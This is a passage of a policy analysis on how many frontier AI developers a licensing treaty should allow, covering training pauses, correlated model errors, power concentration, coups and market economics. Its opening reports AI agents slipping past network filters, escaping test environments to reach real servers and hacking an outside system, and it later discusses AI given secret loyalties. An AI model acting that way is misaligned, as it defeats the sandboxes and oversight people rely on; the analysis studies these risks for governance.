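OpenAI's pause of September 2026 is the clearest recent case of a frontier developer stopping while its rivals could carry on. On 20 September, during a training exercise that involved searching an offline copy of the web, one of its AI agents found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that an automatic monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. According to IANS, it planned to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing further security tests. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government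 sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expects more.

ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running throughout, so the public lost very little. The same would have been true if OpenAI had been the only licensee. People and businesses depend on finished models, and a halt in training delays the next one. Spaceflight is different because a crew in orbit needs a working capsule on a particular day. If a safety fault caused the halt in training, a regulator may prefer that no other developer rush ahead in the meantime.

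Other developers reported similar incidents that summer. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped the test environment and reached real servers. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked an outside system.

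Wrongly configured networks in tests involving outside companies caused both the Anthropic and Meta incidents. If a licensing regime sent every licensee to the same few approved testers, one tester's mistake could affect them all. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and the immediate faults differed, but three leading developers lost control of a model's internet access within a few months. The calculations at the start of this section would overstate the benefit of spare licensees if they were based on such failures being unrelated.

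### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

Separate teams can make the same mistakes, though engineers have long hoped they wouldn't. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) describes a well-known experiment from the 1980s in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write many versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. The same thing happens when AI writes the programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a problem for which 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from one underlying mistake in reasoning.

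*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. In a second set of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points. Accuracy mattered more in the first set, where the errors of two models matched more often the more accurate the models were. Licensees would all be near the frontier, so even under separate ownership their errors might be much less independent than their number suggests.

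Even independent models would share more errors than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allow for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair from 0 (no more shared errors than chance) to 1 (the most possible). They also measured how alike the models were by compressing their answers to other questions together, since text from similar sources compresses better. The most similar pairs scored 0.17 on average and the least similar 0.09, so real differences between models roughly halve the excess of shared errors but don't remove it. Differences in what the answers meant had no such effect, so a regulator could not judge whether two models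 fail independently by reading what they write.

The correlation can be much higher on particular tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven AI systems all failed 11 of 32 difficult medical cases, although pairs of systems gave the same verdict 74 per cent of the time, only somewhat more than the 67 per cent expected if they were independent.

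*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives the closest parallel to the calculation for losing every licensee. All 15 models it tested failed together on 1.6 per cent of the questions. If their errors had been independent and each model had been right only half the time, that figure would have been 0.003 per cent. A few of the shared failures may come from badly written questions, but the pattern fits a common cause, which sets a minimum failure rate that extra models cannot lower. One correct model is also little help unless somebody can tell which one it is. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84 per cent of the time, and the best single model 90 per cent.

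This matters for any plan to have one licensee's AI check another's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would have made too.

Shared errors on examination questions suggest that models trained on similar data by similar methods have similar blind spots, though they do not prove that developers would have accidents together. A flaw in a safety technique could spread in the same way. However, correlation also lowers the chance that at least one licensee fails. If half of each licensee's 2 per cent risk came from a shared flaw, the chance of at least one disaster among ten licensees would be 11 per cent instead of 18, though there would be a 1 per cent chance of all ten failing together. Correlation also weakens the unilateralist's curse. If the judgements of four licensees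 correlated as strongly as the forecasts did, the chance that one of them would wrongly go ahead in the earlier example would fall from 50 to about 29 per cent.

### What a second licensee insures against

Whether a spare is any use depends on the reason for the loss.

| Reason for the loss | Would a second licensee still be working? |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, fraud or bad management | Usually |
| Fire or sabotage at a data centre | Yes, unless both use the same site |
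| Safety halt after an incident | Yes if the fault is local, perhaps not if both use the same tools or tester |
| Flaw in a common training method | Probably not |
| Interrupted supply of chips | No, if both buy from the same factories |
| A government shuts down or seizes its developers | Only if the second licensee is in another country |

The table leaves out theft because a licensee whose model is stolen still has it. A second licensee can't undo a theft, though it might help defend against whoever has the copy.

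Having several licensees protects best against ordinary business failure, but a regime has cheaper ways to deal with that. When a licensee goes bankrupt, its chips, staff and weights still exist. A treaty could require each licensee to leave a copy of its weights, with instructions for running them, with a trusted third party so that another organisation could take over the service. Thieves could target this copy too, so it would need the same protection as the original. The copy would keep existing services running but would not preserve a team that knows how to train the next model.

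A second licensee can preserve that team, and it gives the regulator an alternative if it wants to suspend the first. To take on the first licensee's users, the second needs enough computing power or a right to use the first's data centres, and it must not be too far behind. To protect against a flaw in a common method, it would also have to work differently, for example with other training techniques, another testing company and its own security software. Commercial developers have little reason to work differently, because each tends to adopt whatever works best for the others. The regulator could make different methods a condition of the second licence, but these may be slower or less effective, and the regulator would probably have to pay for the difference.

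## How the number of licensees spreads or concentrates power

A second licensee that could replace the first also limits what the first can do unchallenged. If frontier AI does much of the work of companies, ministries and armies, whoever controls the strongest systems will have great influence over everyone else. The number of licences affects how many people share that control, though less directly than it seems.

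### Merging several projects into one

The most direct comparison comes from Hadshar and Davidson at Forethought, who ask what would change if several Western AGI projects merged into one. The merged project would have more resources than any of the separate ones, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it.

If only one project were licensed, outsiders would probably also get weaker AI. Competing developers have to offer customers good models quickly, whereas a sole licensee could keep its best systems for itself. Everyone else would then be at a disadvantage in business, research and politics.

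The project would also grow closer to its government, because a president can follow one AI project closely but not six. The project would gain access to the state's resources, the government would gain access to the project's AI, and each would become less able to restrain the other.

Forethought's best guess is that centralising frontier AI development in one project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Forethought is very unsure about this, and thinks that how well the arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

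Whether merging AI developers would reduce overall risk depends largely on how likely one thinks each danger is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent would oppose the merger, because it would remove 2 points of risk and add 3, while someone who puts it at 40 per cent would favour the merger, because it would remove 8 points and add 3.

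Forethought lists other ways it could be wrong. The US government might be able to protect one project's weights but not several. Regulation might fail to slow racing between Western companies. China might not speed up much in response to a merger, in which case the West would have a longer lead and more time for caution.

Because China stays outside the merger in this comparison, Forethought's single Western project is closest to a treaty with two licences, one for each side. The worry about concentrated power is stronger for a single worldwide licence, which would remove the foreign rival too. Belfield favours an allied project but concedes that such a project would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

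### Coups with AI in place of soldiers

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case of concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that did their jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of state could staff the government and army with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone inside a developer could give an AI system a secret loyalty that went undetected as governments and armies adopted it. Or a small group could keep to itself AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

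More developers would help most against that kind of exclusive access, if some of them were close behind the leader. They would also make a secret loyalty harder to hide. If each independent team of experts has a 30 per cent chance of finding one, one team will miss it 70 per cent of the time, but four teams will all miss it only 24 per cent of the time. However, rivals can normally test only what a developer releases, and the evidence might be in its training records or weights. The licence would have to give outside experts a right to inspect both.

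Licensing several rival developers gives the least protection against a president who can give orders to every developer in the country. The president would still need several companies to obey, and any of them might refuse or go to the press, but they might do neither if they depend on the state for contracts and licences.

Each extra developer also has leaders who might attempt a coup. If five licensees replace one, and each one's leaders are as likely to try as the single developer's were, the total risk falls only if each attempt is less than a fifth as likely to succeed. That seems plausible when the five are about equally strong. If one is far ahead, its leaders have almost as good a chance of succeeding as a monopolist's would.

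### Counting licensees by weight

Political scientists have a similar problem when they count parties, because a parliament with one large party and four tiny ones works differently from one with five equal parties. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, proposed a measure that takes size into account. The effective number of parties is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each party's share.

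The same formula works for licensees. If one of five has 60 per cent of the world's frontier computing power and the others have 10 per cent each, the effective number is

1/(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 1/0.40 = 2.5

| Shares of computing power | Licensees | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Five with 20% each | 5 | 5.0 |
| One with 60%, four with 10% each | 5 | 2.5 |
| One with 60%, eight with 5% each | 9 | 2.6 |
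| One with 40%, four with 15% each | 5 | 4.0 |
| Two with 44% each, one with 12% | 3 | 2.5 |

Splitting the same 40 per cent among eight small licensees instead of four barely changes the result. No number of small licensees could raise it above 2.8 while the leader keeps 60 per cent. Keeping the four small licensees but cutting the leader's share to 40 per cent raises it to 4. A regime meant to spread power could therefore do more by limiting the largest licensee's share than by admitting more small licensees.

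Two groups of licensees can have the same effective number but different balances of power. A licensee with 60 per cent of the computing power outweighs four rivals with 10 per cent each, even combined. When three licensees have 44, 44 and 12 per cent, any two outweigh the third. The effective number is 2.5 in both cases, so a regulator should also look at the largest share. Trinity College Dublin's guide to the measure warns against using it in place of the actual number of parties. The actual number of licensees still matters for inspection and security, because inspectors have to visit even a licensee with 5 per cent of the computing power, and thieves can still steal its model.

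The result also depends on what the shares measure. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reports concentration indexes that can be converted into effective numbers. By one measure of who produces frontier models, production in 2025 was as concentrated as if about 20 developers had equal shares. By usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers is about 9. The effective number of countries was only about 2.4, because Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of the frontier models in the 2025 sample and American ones 41 per cent.

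The figure of 20 surely overstates how widely power is spread. The sample contains 164 models from a single year, and a model months behind the best ones counts the same as they do. Shares of computing power would better indicate who could build the next frontier model, and inspectors would already be collecting those figures.

### Licensees that share a government, owner or supplier

Suppose the licensee with 60 per cent and two of those with 10 per cent are in one country, and the other two are in another. If each government controls its own licensees, the two governments hold shares of 80 and 20 per cent, and the effective number falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If all five are in one country, it falls to 1.

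Adding up a country's licensees like this would be wrong if they can defy their government. A company that can sue the government, speak to journalists and turn down a contract keeps some independence. Where officials can give orders that no court will review, five licensees spread power little more than one would. Most countries fall somewhere in between. American companies do sue their government, but in June 2026 federal officials held back both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without needing a new law.

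Licensees in different countries may still depend on the same suppliers. As *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes, the Dutch company ASML has a unique position in the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC is central to making and packaging them, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory they need. Nvidia supplies the leading AI chips and widely used software for them. A firm's total market share can understate how much others depend on it, because some of these inputs are very hard to replace. Governments can also restrict exports of chips, equipment and cloud services, which gives them influence over developers abroad.

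Some companies that supply AI developers also invest in them and compete with them. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. Google also trains its own Gemini models, which compete with Anthropic's. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) concludes that competition authorities should examine the entire supply chain and not just count the companies that offer models.

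A shared supplier reduces licensees' independence more for some decisions than for others. A chip maker that serves all five licensees could stop frontier training at every one of them, so it may be the only centre of power over that decision. It would have much less influence over whether one licensee reports another's misconduct. An investor in both might have more, because a scandal at either would cost it money and it could press both to keep quiet.

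A regime could require applicants to declare such ties, using categories from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) such as investment, ownership, partnership, the supply of goods or services, and one-sided dependency. Personal ties would be harder to record. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of people at frontier developers as small and dense, and traces nearly every important frontier model back through OpenAI, which hired heavily from Google Brain. Personal ties make it easier for former colleagues to hear about trouble at a rival, but also to reach private agreements.

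The number of independent licensees may shrink after the treaty takes effect. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that frontier developers are commercially fragile because they have borrowed far ahead of their earnings. It says other companies would probably buy any that failed. If the licensee with 60 per cent bought one with 10 per cent, the effective number would fall from 2.5 to 1.9. A treaty that limits concentration would therefore need rules on mergers and on whether a buyer also acquires the licence.

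### Two powers or many

International-relations scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued for several in their 1964 paper *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They looked at how the number of powers affects the chance that none becomes dominant, most survive and no large war breaks out.

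Two powers are on opposite sides of every dispute between them, but when there are more, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another, and third parties can mediate. The number of possible relationships rises from one with two powers to three with three and ten with five. Each power also has to divide its attention among its rivals. If it does so equally, each rival gets 50 per cent when there are three powers and 25 per cent when there are five. Deutsch and Singer thought that an arms race requires a minimum level of attention to a rival, and that extra powers could therefore keep one from starting.

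Deutsch and Singer did not think a wider spread of power would work forever. In the model they used, systems with many powers also destroy themselves in the long run. They hoped mainly that the wider spread would allow time to find a better basis for world order.

Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view. He thought that divided attention leads to miscalculation, and that the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to deter each other and restrain their allies. The United States restrained Britain and France, for example, when they seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz (2000) returned to the argument in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, writing that as the number of powers grows, each becomes less certain of how strong the others are, and it is hard to judge whether a coalition will hold together.

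In a regime with one large licensee and several small ones, the small ones might be able to restrain the leader together, but only if each trusts the rest to join in. Deutsch and Singer's argument would also lose much of its force, because everyone would watch the leader instead of dividing their attention equally.

Wayman (1984) argues in *Bipolarity and War* that Waltz was partly discussing a different question from Deutsch and Singer. Waltz was mainly concerned with how many countries were strong, while Deutsch and Singer were mainly concerned with whether countries had divided into two hostile camps. Wayman found almost no correlation between these two characteristics in data on the great powers from 1815 to 1965.

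He classed power as spread among many states when the two strongest held no more than half of the great powers' combined capabilities. That was true 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of interstate wars involving great powers began in those years. Three-quarters of those wars were large, including both world wars, compared with a quarter of the wars that began in other years. This supports Waltz on the size of wars, though not on how often they happen. In the twentieth century, less war tended to follow when alliances became less divided into two camps, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but in the nineteenth century more war tended to follow.

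If Wayman is right, treaty drafters should consider how licensees are aligned as well as how many there are. Three strong American licensees and two strong Chinese ones would be many strong parties split into two hostile camps, much like Europe in 1914. But licensees are companies and laboratories without armies, and Wayman calls his analysis preliminary. The comparison works better for governments. Germany backed Austria-Hungary in 1914 partly because it had no other ally in Europe, and a government with only one frontier developer might similarly find it hard to refuse what that developer wanted. Having two or three licensees in each country would make it easier for governments to refuse.

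### Checks inside a single project

A single project could reproduce some of the benefits of competition. Forethought suggests that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The project could do only the main training and safety testing, publish its risk analyses, and accept limits on making money, buying advertising, lobbying and investing in media companies.

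If several countries owned the project, they could also check one another through their votes. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar discusses Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure. The American member began with 61 per cent of the votes, but major decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States could therefore block a major decision but not make one alone.

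The effect of a supermajority rule depends on what happens when members cannot agree. Suppose one country has 52 per cent of the votes and major decisions need two-thirds. If each large training run needs approval, other members with just over a third of the votes can block it. If training continues unless members vote to halt it, the largest member can keep it going alone. Under a simple majority, the largest member decides everything.

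*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a global project could make AI development more democratic and would let governments keep imposing restrictions on it. It also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of its founding states.

Forethought's main objection to internal checks is that they are only policy, which a project with enormous power could ignore. A company with rivals offers good access because it would otherwise lose customers, while a monopoly does so only because a rule requires it. This objection is serious, but a government that can rewrite a project's charter may also be able to cancel a rival's licence or force two companies to merge. Closing a working company is still slower and more visible than changing a voting rule, and it leaves behind skilled people with a reason to complain. Rivals therefore seem the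 stronger safeguard, especially if courts protect their licences.

Several strong developers can also act together against everyone else. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes a scenario called "silicon blackmail", in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. The cartel condition suggests that colluding is easier when there are few firms. Two licensees that trust each other enough to keep to a slowdown could also agree to hide a dangerous result from inspectors, or threaten together to withdraw services that a government depends on. With five or six licensees, both the slowdown and the collusion would be harder to maintain.

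### When the extra licensees are weak or in the same state

Having more licensees brings some benefits even if they are not strong, and others even if they are all in the same country.

| Benefit | If the extra licensees are far behind | If they are strong but in the same state |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who can expose misconduct | Mostly kept, if they can examine the leader's systems | Kept, unless the government is responsible or makes the evidence secret |
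| Another source of AI for outsiders | Kept for ordinary uses, lost where only the best model will do | Kept until the government restricts access |
| Nobody has exclusive use of the strongest AI | Lost | Kept against a company's leaders, mostly lost against the government |
| A developer outside one government's control | Kept in part, if it is in another state | Lost |

A fourth strong American licensee would give Americans some protection from the leaders of the other three, but would do very little to protect other countries from the United States. A first licensee outside the United States and China could do more to protect its home country and that country's allies, because neither the American nor the Chinese government could simply order it to stop. But it would still need chips, and if the only suitable ones came from factories that followed American or Chinese rules, either government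 could hold it back by restricting its supply.

The regime could instead make weak licensees stronger. Forethought suggests requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The regime could also require the project to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as its best one. Either rule would limit the leader's advantage without adding a licensee. Selling access is much safer, because every sale of weights creates another copy that could be stolen.

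## Competition, duplicated cost and protection of incumbents

A cap on licences would limit how many companies can sell frontier AI as well as how many can train it. With fewer sellers, customers would probably pay more. But there would also be less duplicated work, because every seller has to train its own models and much of that work repeats what its rivals have already done.

### Why seven firms enter when three would be best

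Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, compare the number of firms that choose to enter a market with the number a government would choose if it could control entry but not prices. A new firm gains from the sales it takes from rivals, but society gains little from them because the buyers would have had the product anyway. Mankiw and Whinston call this effect business stealing. When each firm must also pay a fixed cost to set up, business stealing tends to lead too many firms to enter.

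In the standard example, n identical firms sell the same product. Each pays a fixed cost F to enter and then chooses how much to produce. The price falls by one for every extra unit sold, and a is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of making a unit. Each firm sells a/(n + 1) units at a margin of a/(n + 1), so it earns a²/(n + 1)² before paying F. Firms keep entering until these earnings only just cover the fixed cost:

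(n + 1)² = a²/F

The combined gain to buyers and firms is (a²/2) × (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) − nF, which is highest when

(n + 1)³ = a²/F

If a²/F is 64, seven firms enter but three would be best. The table gives the figures for F = 1 and a = 8.

| Firms | Margin per unit | Buyers' gain | Firms' total profit | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 14.2 | 12.2 | 26.4 |
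| 3 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 27.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 20.5 | 6.2 | 26.7 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 24.5 |

The fourth firm sells 1.6 units, but 1.2 of them replace sales by the other three. The remaining 0.4 units are worth 0.72 more to buyers than they cost to make, which is less than the firm's fixed cost of 1. The firm enters anyway, because it makes a profit of 1.56.

Two, three and four firms give almost the same combined gain. Free entry falls 2.5 short of the best outcome and a single firm falls 4 short, so on these figures a monopoly would be worse than having no cap.

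Seven firms would be best for buyers. Three is the best number overall only if a dollar of profit counts as much as a dollar saved by buyers. A national government might weigh the two equally, since it can tax the profits. Under a treaty, most of the profits would go to the few countries with licensees, while buyers would be everywhere. A government without a licensee would therefore have an economic reason to ask for a higher cap.

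### What the model leaves out

A frontier licensee may endanger people who aren't its customers, which is a reason to license fewer firms than the model implies. In the example, the third firm adds 0.56 to the combined gain after its fixed cost. If each licensee also caused an expected harm of 0.6 to outsiders, two licensees would be better than three. If that harm were more than about 3.4, one would be best.

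New products are a reason to license more developers. The firms in the example all sell the same product, but a newcomer with a different one benefits buyers by more than it can charge them, so too few firms may enter. Mankiw and Whinston show that this effect can be stronger or weaker than business stealing, depending on what buyers want. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) finds that too few firms always enter when each newcomer leads its rivals to produce more. This could happen in AI if one developer's discoveries improved everyone's models. The danger of concentrated political power is another reason to license more developers, at least if they are strong and independent.

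The model also assumes that firms compete. If they formed a cartel, extra firms would add to costs without lowering the price. In the example, three colluding firms would produce a combined gain of only 21, less than the gain from one firm or from seven competing firms. Licensees that met regularly to agree on a slowdown would also have more opportunities to fix prices, so a regime with a low cap would need a competition authority to monitor those meetings.

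### Training as the fixed cost

Training a model and doing the research behind it are largely fixed costs, because they don't depend on how many people use the model. These costs have grown quickly. According to *Our latest work*, an index published by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual spending would be about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. The total probably includes computing power used to answer customers' requests, which is not a fixed cost because it grows with sales.

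Higher fixed costs do not necessarily leave room for fewer developers, because in the economic model both the number that enter and the best number depend on the ratio a²/F. If a² and F both grew fourfold, seven firms would still enter and three would still be best. Developers also choose how much to spend, and a larger market gives each a reason to spend more on having the best AI model.

A treaty that limited the size of training runs would interrupt this escalation. If it cut the fixed cost to a quarter without reducing demand, fifteen firms would want to enter instead of seven, and the best number would rise from three to five. Limits on training could therefore make a cap on developers more restrictive than negotiators expected.

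Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading AI companies but expect economies of scale and scope to push the market towards concentration. As a company grows, it can spread the cost of training over more customers, and it can use one model for many different jobs. They also worry that the market could tip, with one company's lead becoming self-reinforcing. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their work, warns that the market for the most advanced models could become extremely concentrated. It adds that developers will have growing incentives to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with companies that sell AI products to consumers. A concentrated market can still be competitive, however. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that concentration may rise because more efficient firms win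 customers.

The market had not tipped by late 2026, and the order of the leaders had changed. In a November 2024 talk summarised by Princeton University (2025), Korinek showed a ranking of models by users' preferences, with Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied for first, closely followed by xAI, China's 01.AI and Anthropic. A cap of three based on that ranking would have excluded Anthropic, which two years later had one of the strongest public models. This is a serious drawback of fixing the list of developers early, and the entry model does not include it because all its firms are identical.

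Followers also catch up quickly. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch infers that a company could not easily keep a market advantage without continuing to improve its models. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen steeply as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. By another estimate, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another. Competition is only part of the reason, since better chips and algorithms would also reduce a monopolist's costs.

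Unlicensed developers could put pressure on licensees' prices by selling models trained just below the threshold. The effect would depend on where the threshold was and how fast the frontier moved. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP while licensees' training runs started there and grew fourfold a year, after three years those runs would use 64 times as much compute as any unlicensed developer's. Customers who needed the best model would then have to buy from a licensee. Slower growth at the frontier would keep unlicensed developers closer, which would protect customers as well as give safety researchers time.

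### Three mobile networks or four

Mobile phone networks provide the best evidence on how the number of licences affects prices and investment. Radio spectrum is scarce, so governments usually license only three or four networks in each country. Mergers and new licences have changed that number at different times in different countries, so researchers can compare the results.

*Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2017) uses phone tariffs and company accounts from 33 countries between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the effects of a merger between two of four equal networks. Customers' bills would rise by 16.3 per cent, with a plausible range from 7.9 to 24.7 per cent, and each remaining network would invest 19.3 per cent more. This implies that total investment would fall by about a tenth, because there would be three networks instead of four,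 but the direct estimates of total investment are too imprecise to confirm a fall. Genakos and colleagues also point out that the same spending may achieve more when fewer firms duplicate each other's equipment.

Real mergers often involve the smaller networks, which makes the expected effects smaller. When Austrian networks with 19 and 11 per cent of the market merged in 2013, the same method predicted a 6.6 per cent rise in bills.

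Later research commissioned by the European Commission covered 29 countries from 2009 to 2019. According to BEREC's *Europe's Telecom Reality Check* (2026), a draft report by the European Union's telecoms regulators, one extra network was associated with 7 per cent less revenue per customer and 10 per cent more investment in the country as a whole. The same research found no reliable link with investment when it used other methods.

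The networks' trade body, the GSMA, disagrees. Amaya, Bahia and Castells (2026), in *Efficient operator scale in European mobile markets*, report that since 2016 European countries with three networks have had 48 per cent more investment per connection than those with four, and speeds 15 per cent higher, with no significant difference in price. They find that investment is highest when the effective number of networks is between 2.5 and 3.2. Some of the 48 per cent may reflect differences in wealth, since Genakos and colleagues found that investment rises almost in proportion to national income. But the GSMA's economists also studied individual mergers, and found that investment per connection rose by 33 to 45 per cent afterwards and that speeds eventually improved.

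The GSMA's members want regulators to approve their mergers, which is a reason for caution about its results. But its data are more recent, from a period when networks carried far more traffic for less revenue per customer, so the best number of networks may have fallen. All three sets of results are consistent with a larger network investing more than a smaller one, and they conflict mainly over whether customers pay for that investment.

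*Market Structure, Investment, and Technical Efficiencies in Mobile Telecommunications* (Elliott, Houngbonon and colleagues, 2024) models the French market in 2015. Orange, one of the French networks, helped to fund the work. In the model, each extra network lowers prices but also slows downloads, because the same spectrum is split more ways. Consumers as a whole do best with eight networks, while those with high incomes, who value speed more, do best with five. The combined gain to consumers and firms is highest with four.

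Going from four networks to three would cost each consumer about 67 cents and give the firms about 61 cents per person. The two plans in the model cost roughly €15 and €30 a month. The net loss of five cents is within the margin of error, so the choice between three and four networks mostly affects how money is divided between consumers and firms. The outcome with three networks is slightly worse if one has half the spectrum and the others have a quarter each.

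Frontier AI would most closely resemble the mobile market if a treaty fixed the total compute for training. Three licensees could then each train larger models than ten could, much as three networks can each offer faster downloads. Without such a limit, an extra developer would not reduce how much compute the others may use, though it would still compete with them for chips and electricity. The mobile studies also do not cover catastrophic risk, and they compare numbers of sellers within one country, whereas a treaty would set the number for the whole world.

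A one-off price increase probably matters less in AI than in mobile telephony, because AI prices fall much faster. Genakos and colleagues calculate that a merger which raised bills by 20 per cent took customers back to the prices of eight or nine quarters earlier. If the price of a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, a 16 per cent increase takes customers back by less than a month. A slower decline in prices would hurt them much more. If having fewer licensees reduced the yearly fall from tenfold to fivefold, prices after two years would be four times what they would otherwise have been. The mobile evidence cannot show whether having fewer licensees would slow the decline in this way.

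### Who gains from a short list of licensees

When GPT-4 was the leading model, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that lobbying for licences can amount to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. They wrote that licensed companies would gain influence over policy and could dismiss critics as outsiders who do not understand the technology. Critics of pacing made a similar charge in 2026 about the companies' request for an antitrust exemption.

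Kapoor and Narayanan also think relying on a few models is dangerous in itself. A security flaw in one model could affect thousands of products. If all employers used the same model to screen applications, it could reject the same applicant everywhere. The two would rather have academics, companies and charities all developing and testing advanced models. More developers would reduce these dangers, though perhaps by less than Kapoor and Narayanan hope, because models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

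The entry model shows why the charge of capture is plausible. Under free entry, the seven firms make no profit. A cap of three gives the licensees a total profit of 9, and they would lose 4.3 of it if the regulator admitted a fourth. Buyers would gain 2.5 from the fourth firm, but spread across so many people that few would lobby for it. Lobbying is itself a cost, and if the three licensees spent more than 28 per cent of their profit on it, the cap would leave society worse off than free entry, even if the rest of the model were right.

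A former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that broadcasting licences came to protect the businesses that held them. The licences were meant to prevent interference and to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually persuaded regulators to weaken or drop those expectations. Instead of licensing AI, he would prefer a new agency to enforce standards for everyone who offers it.

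Standards without licences could deal with fraud, discrimination and other harms that arise when people use a model. They would work less well against harm that begins during training, because a regulator might not learn of a dangerous training run until it had finished. The FCC's history is therefore a better argument against a permanent cap on the number of developers than against requiring permission.

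A rule that benefits a company can still be a good one. Safety rules that keep out careless competitors benefit both airlines and passengers. A more useful test is whether companies still support licensing under conditions that remove the extra profit they would gain from it.

### Conditions that limit the advantage

The simplest condition is a licence fee, which Mankiw and Whinston suggest as a way to discourage excessive entry. It would also recover part of the windfall. In the example, a fee of 2 would leave each of three licensees with a profit of 1 and raise 6 for the public. A fourth firm would lose money if it paid the fee, so the regime would not need a cap. But if regulators misjudged demand or costs, the fee could result in too many or too few licensees.

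Regulators can also control prices and access. Britain approved the merger of Vodafone and Three in December 2024, reducing the number of mobile networks from four to three. According to BEREC, the merged company had to carry out a joint network plan and, for three years, cap some of its tariffs and offer set wholesale terms to other sellers. A year after the merger, with the caps still in force, Vodafone reported that prices for plans without a handset had stayed flat or fallen in real terms. Earlier mergers in Austria, Ireland and Germany came with access for virtual operators, which sell mobile service over other companies' networks. BEREC found some evidence that prices there still rose in the short to medium term, compared with what they would have been without the mergers.

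A three-year price cap would be almost useless for AI. If the price of a given capability would otherwise fall tenfold a year, a cap set at today's price would be a thousand times too high after three years. The regulator would have to lower it continually, which requires detailed knowledge of licensees' costs. Rules on access would probably stay useful for longer. A licence could require its holder to offer every customer the same models on the same date and terms, and forbid it to favour its own products. Regulators would need an exception for models too dangerous to sell widely, and a licensee could misuse that exception to keep its best model for itself.

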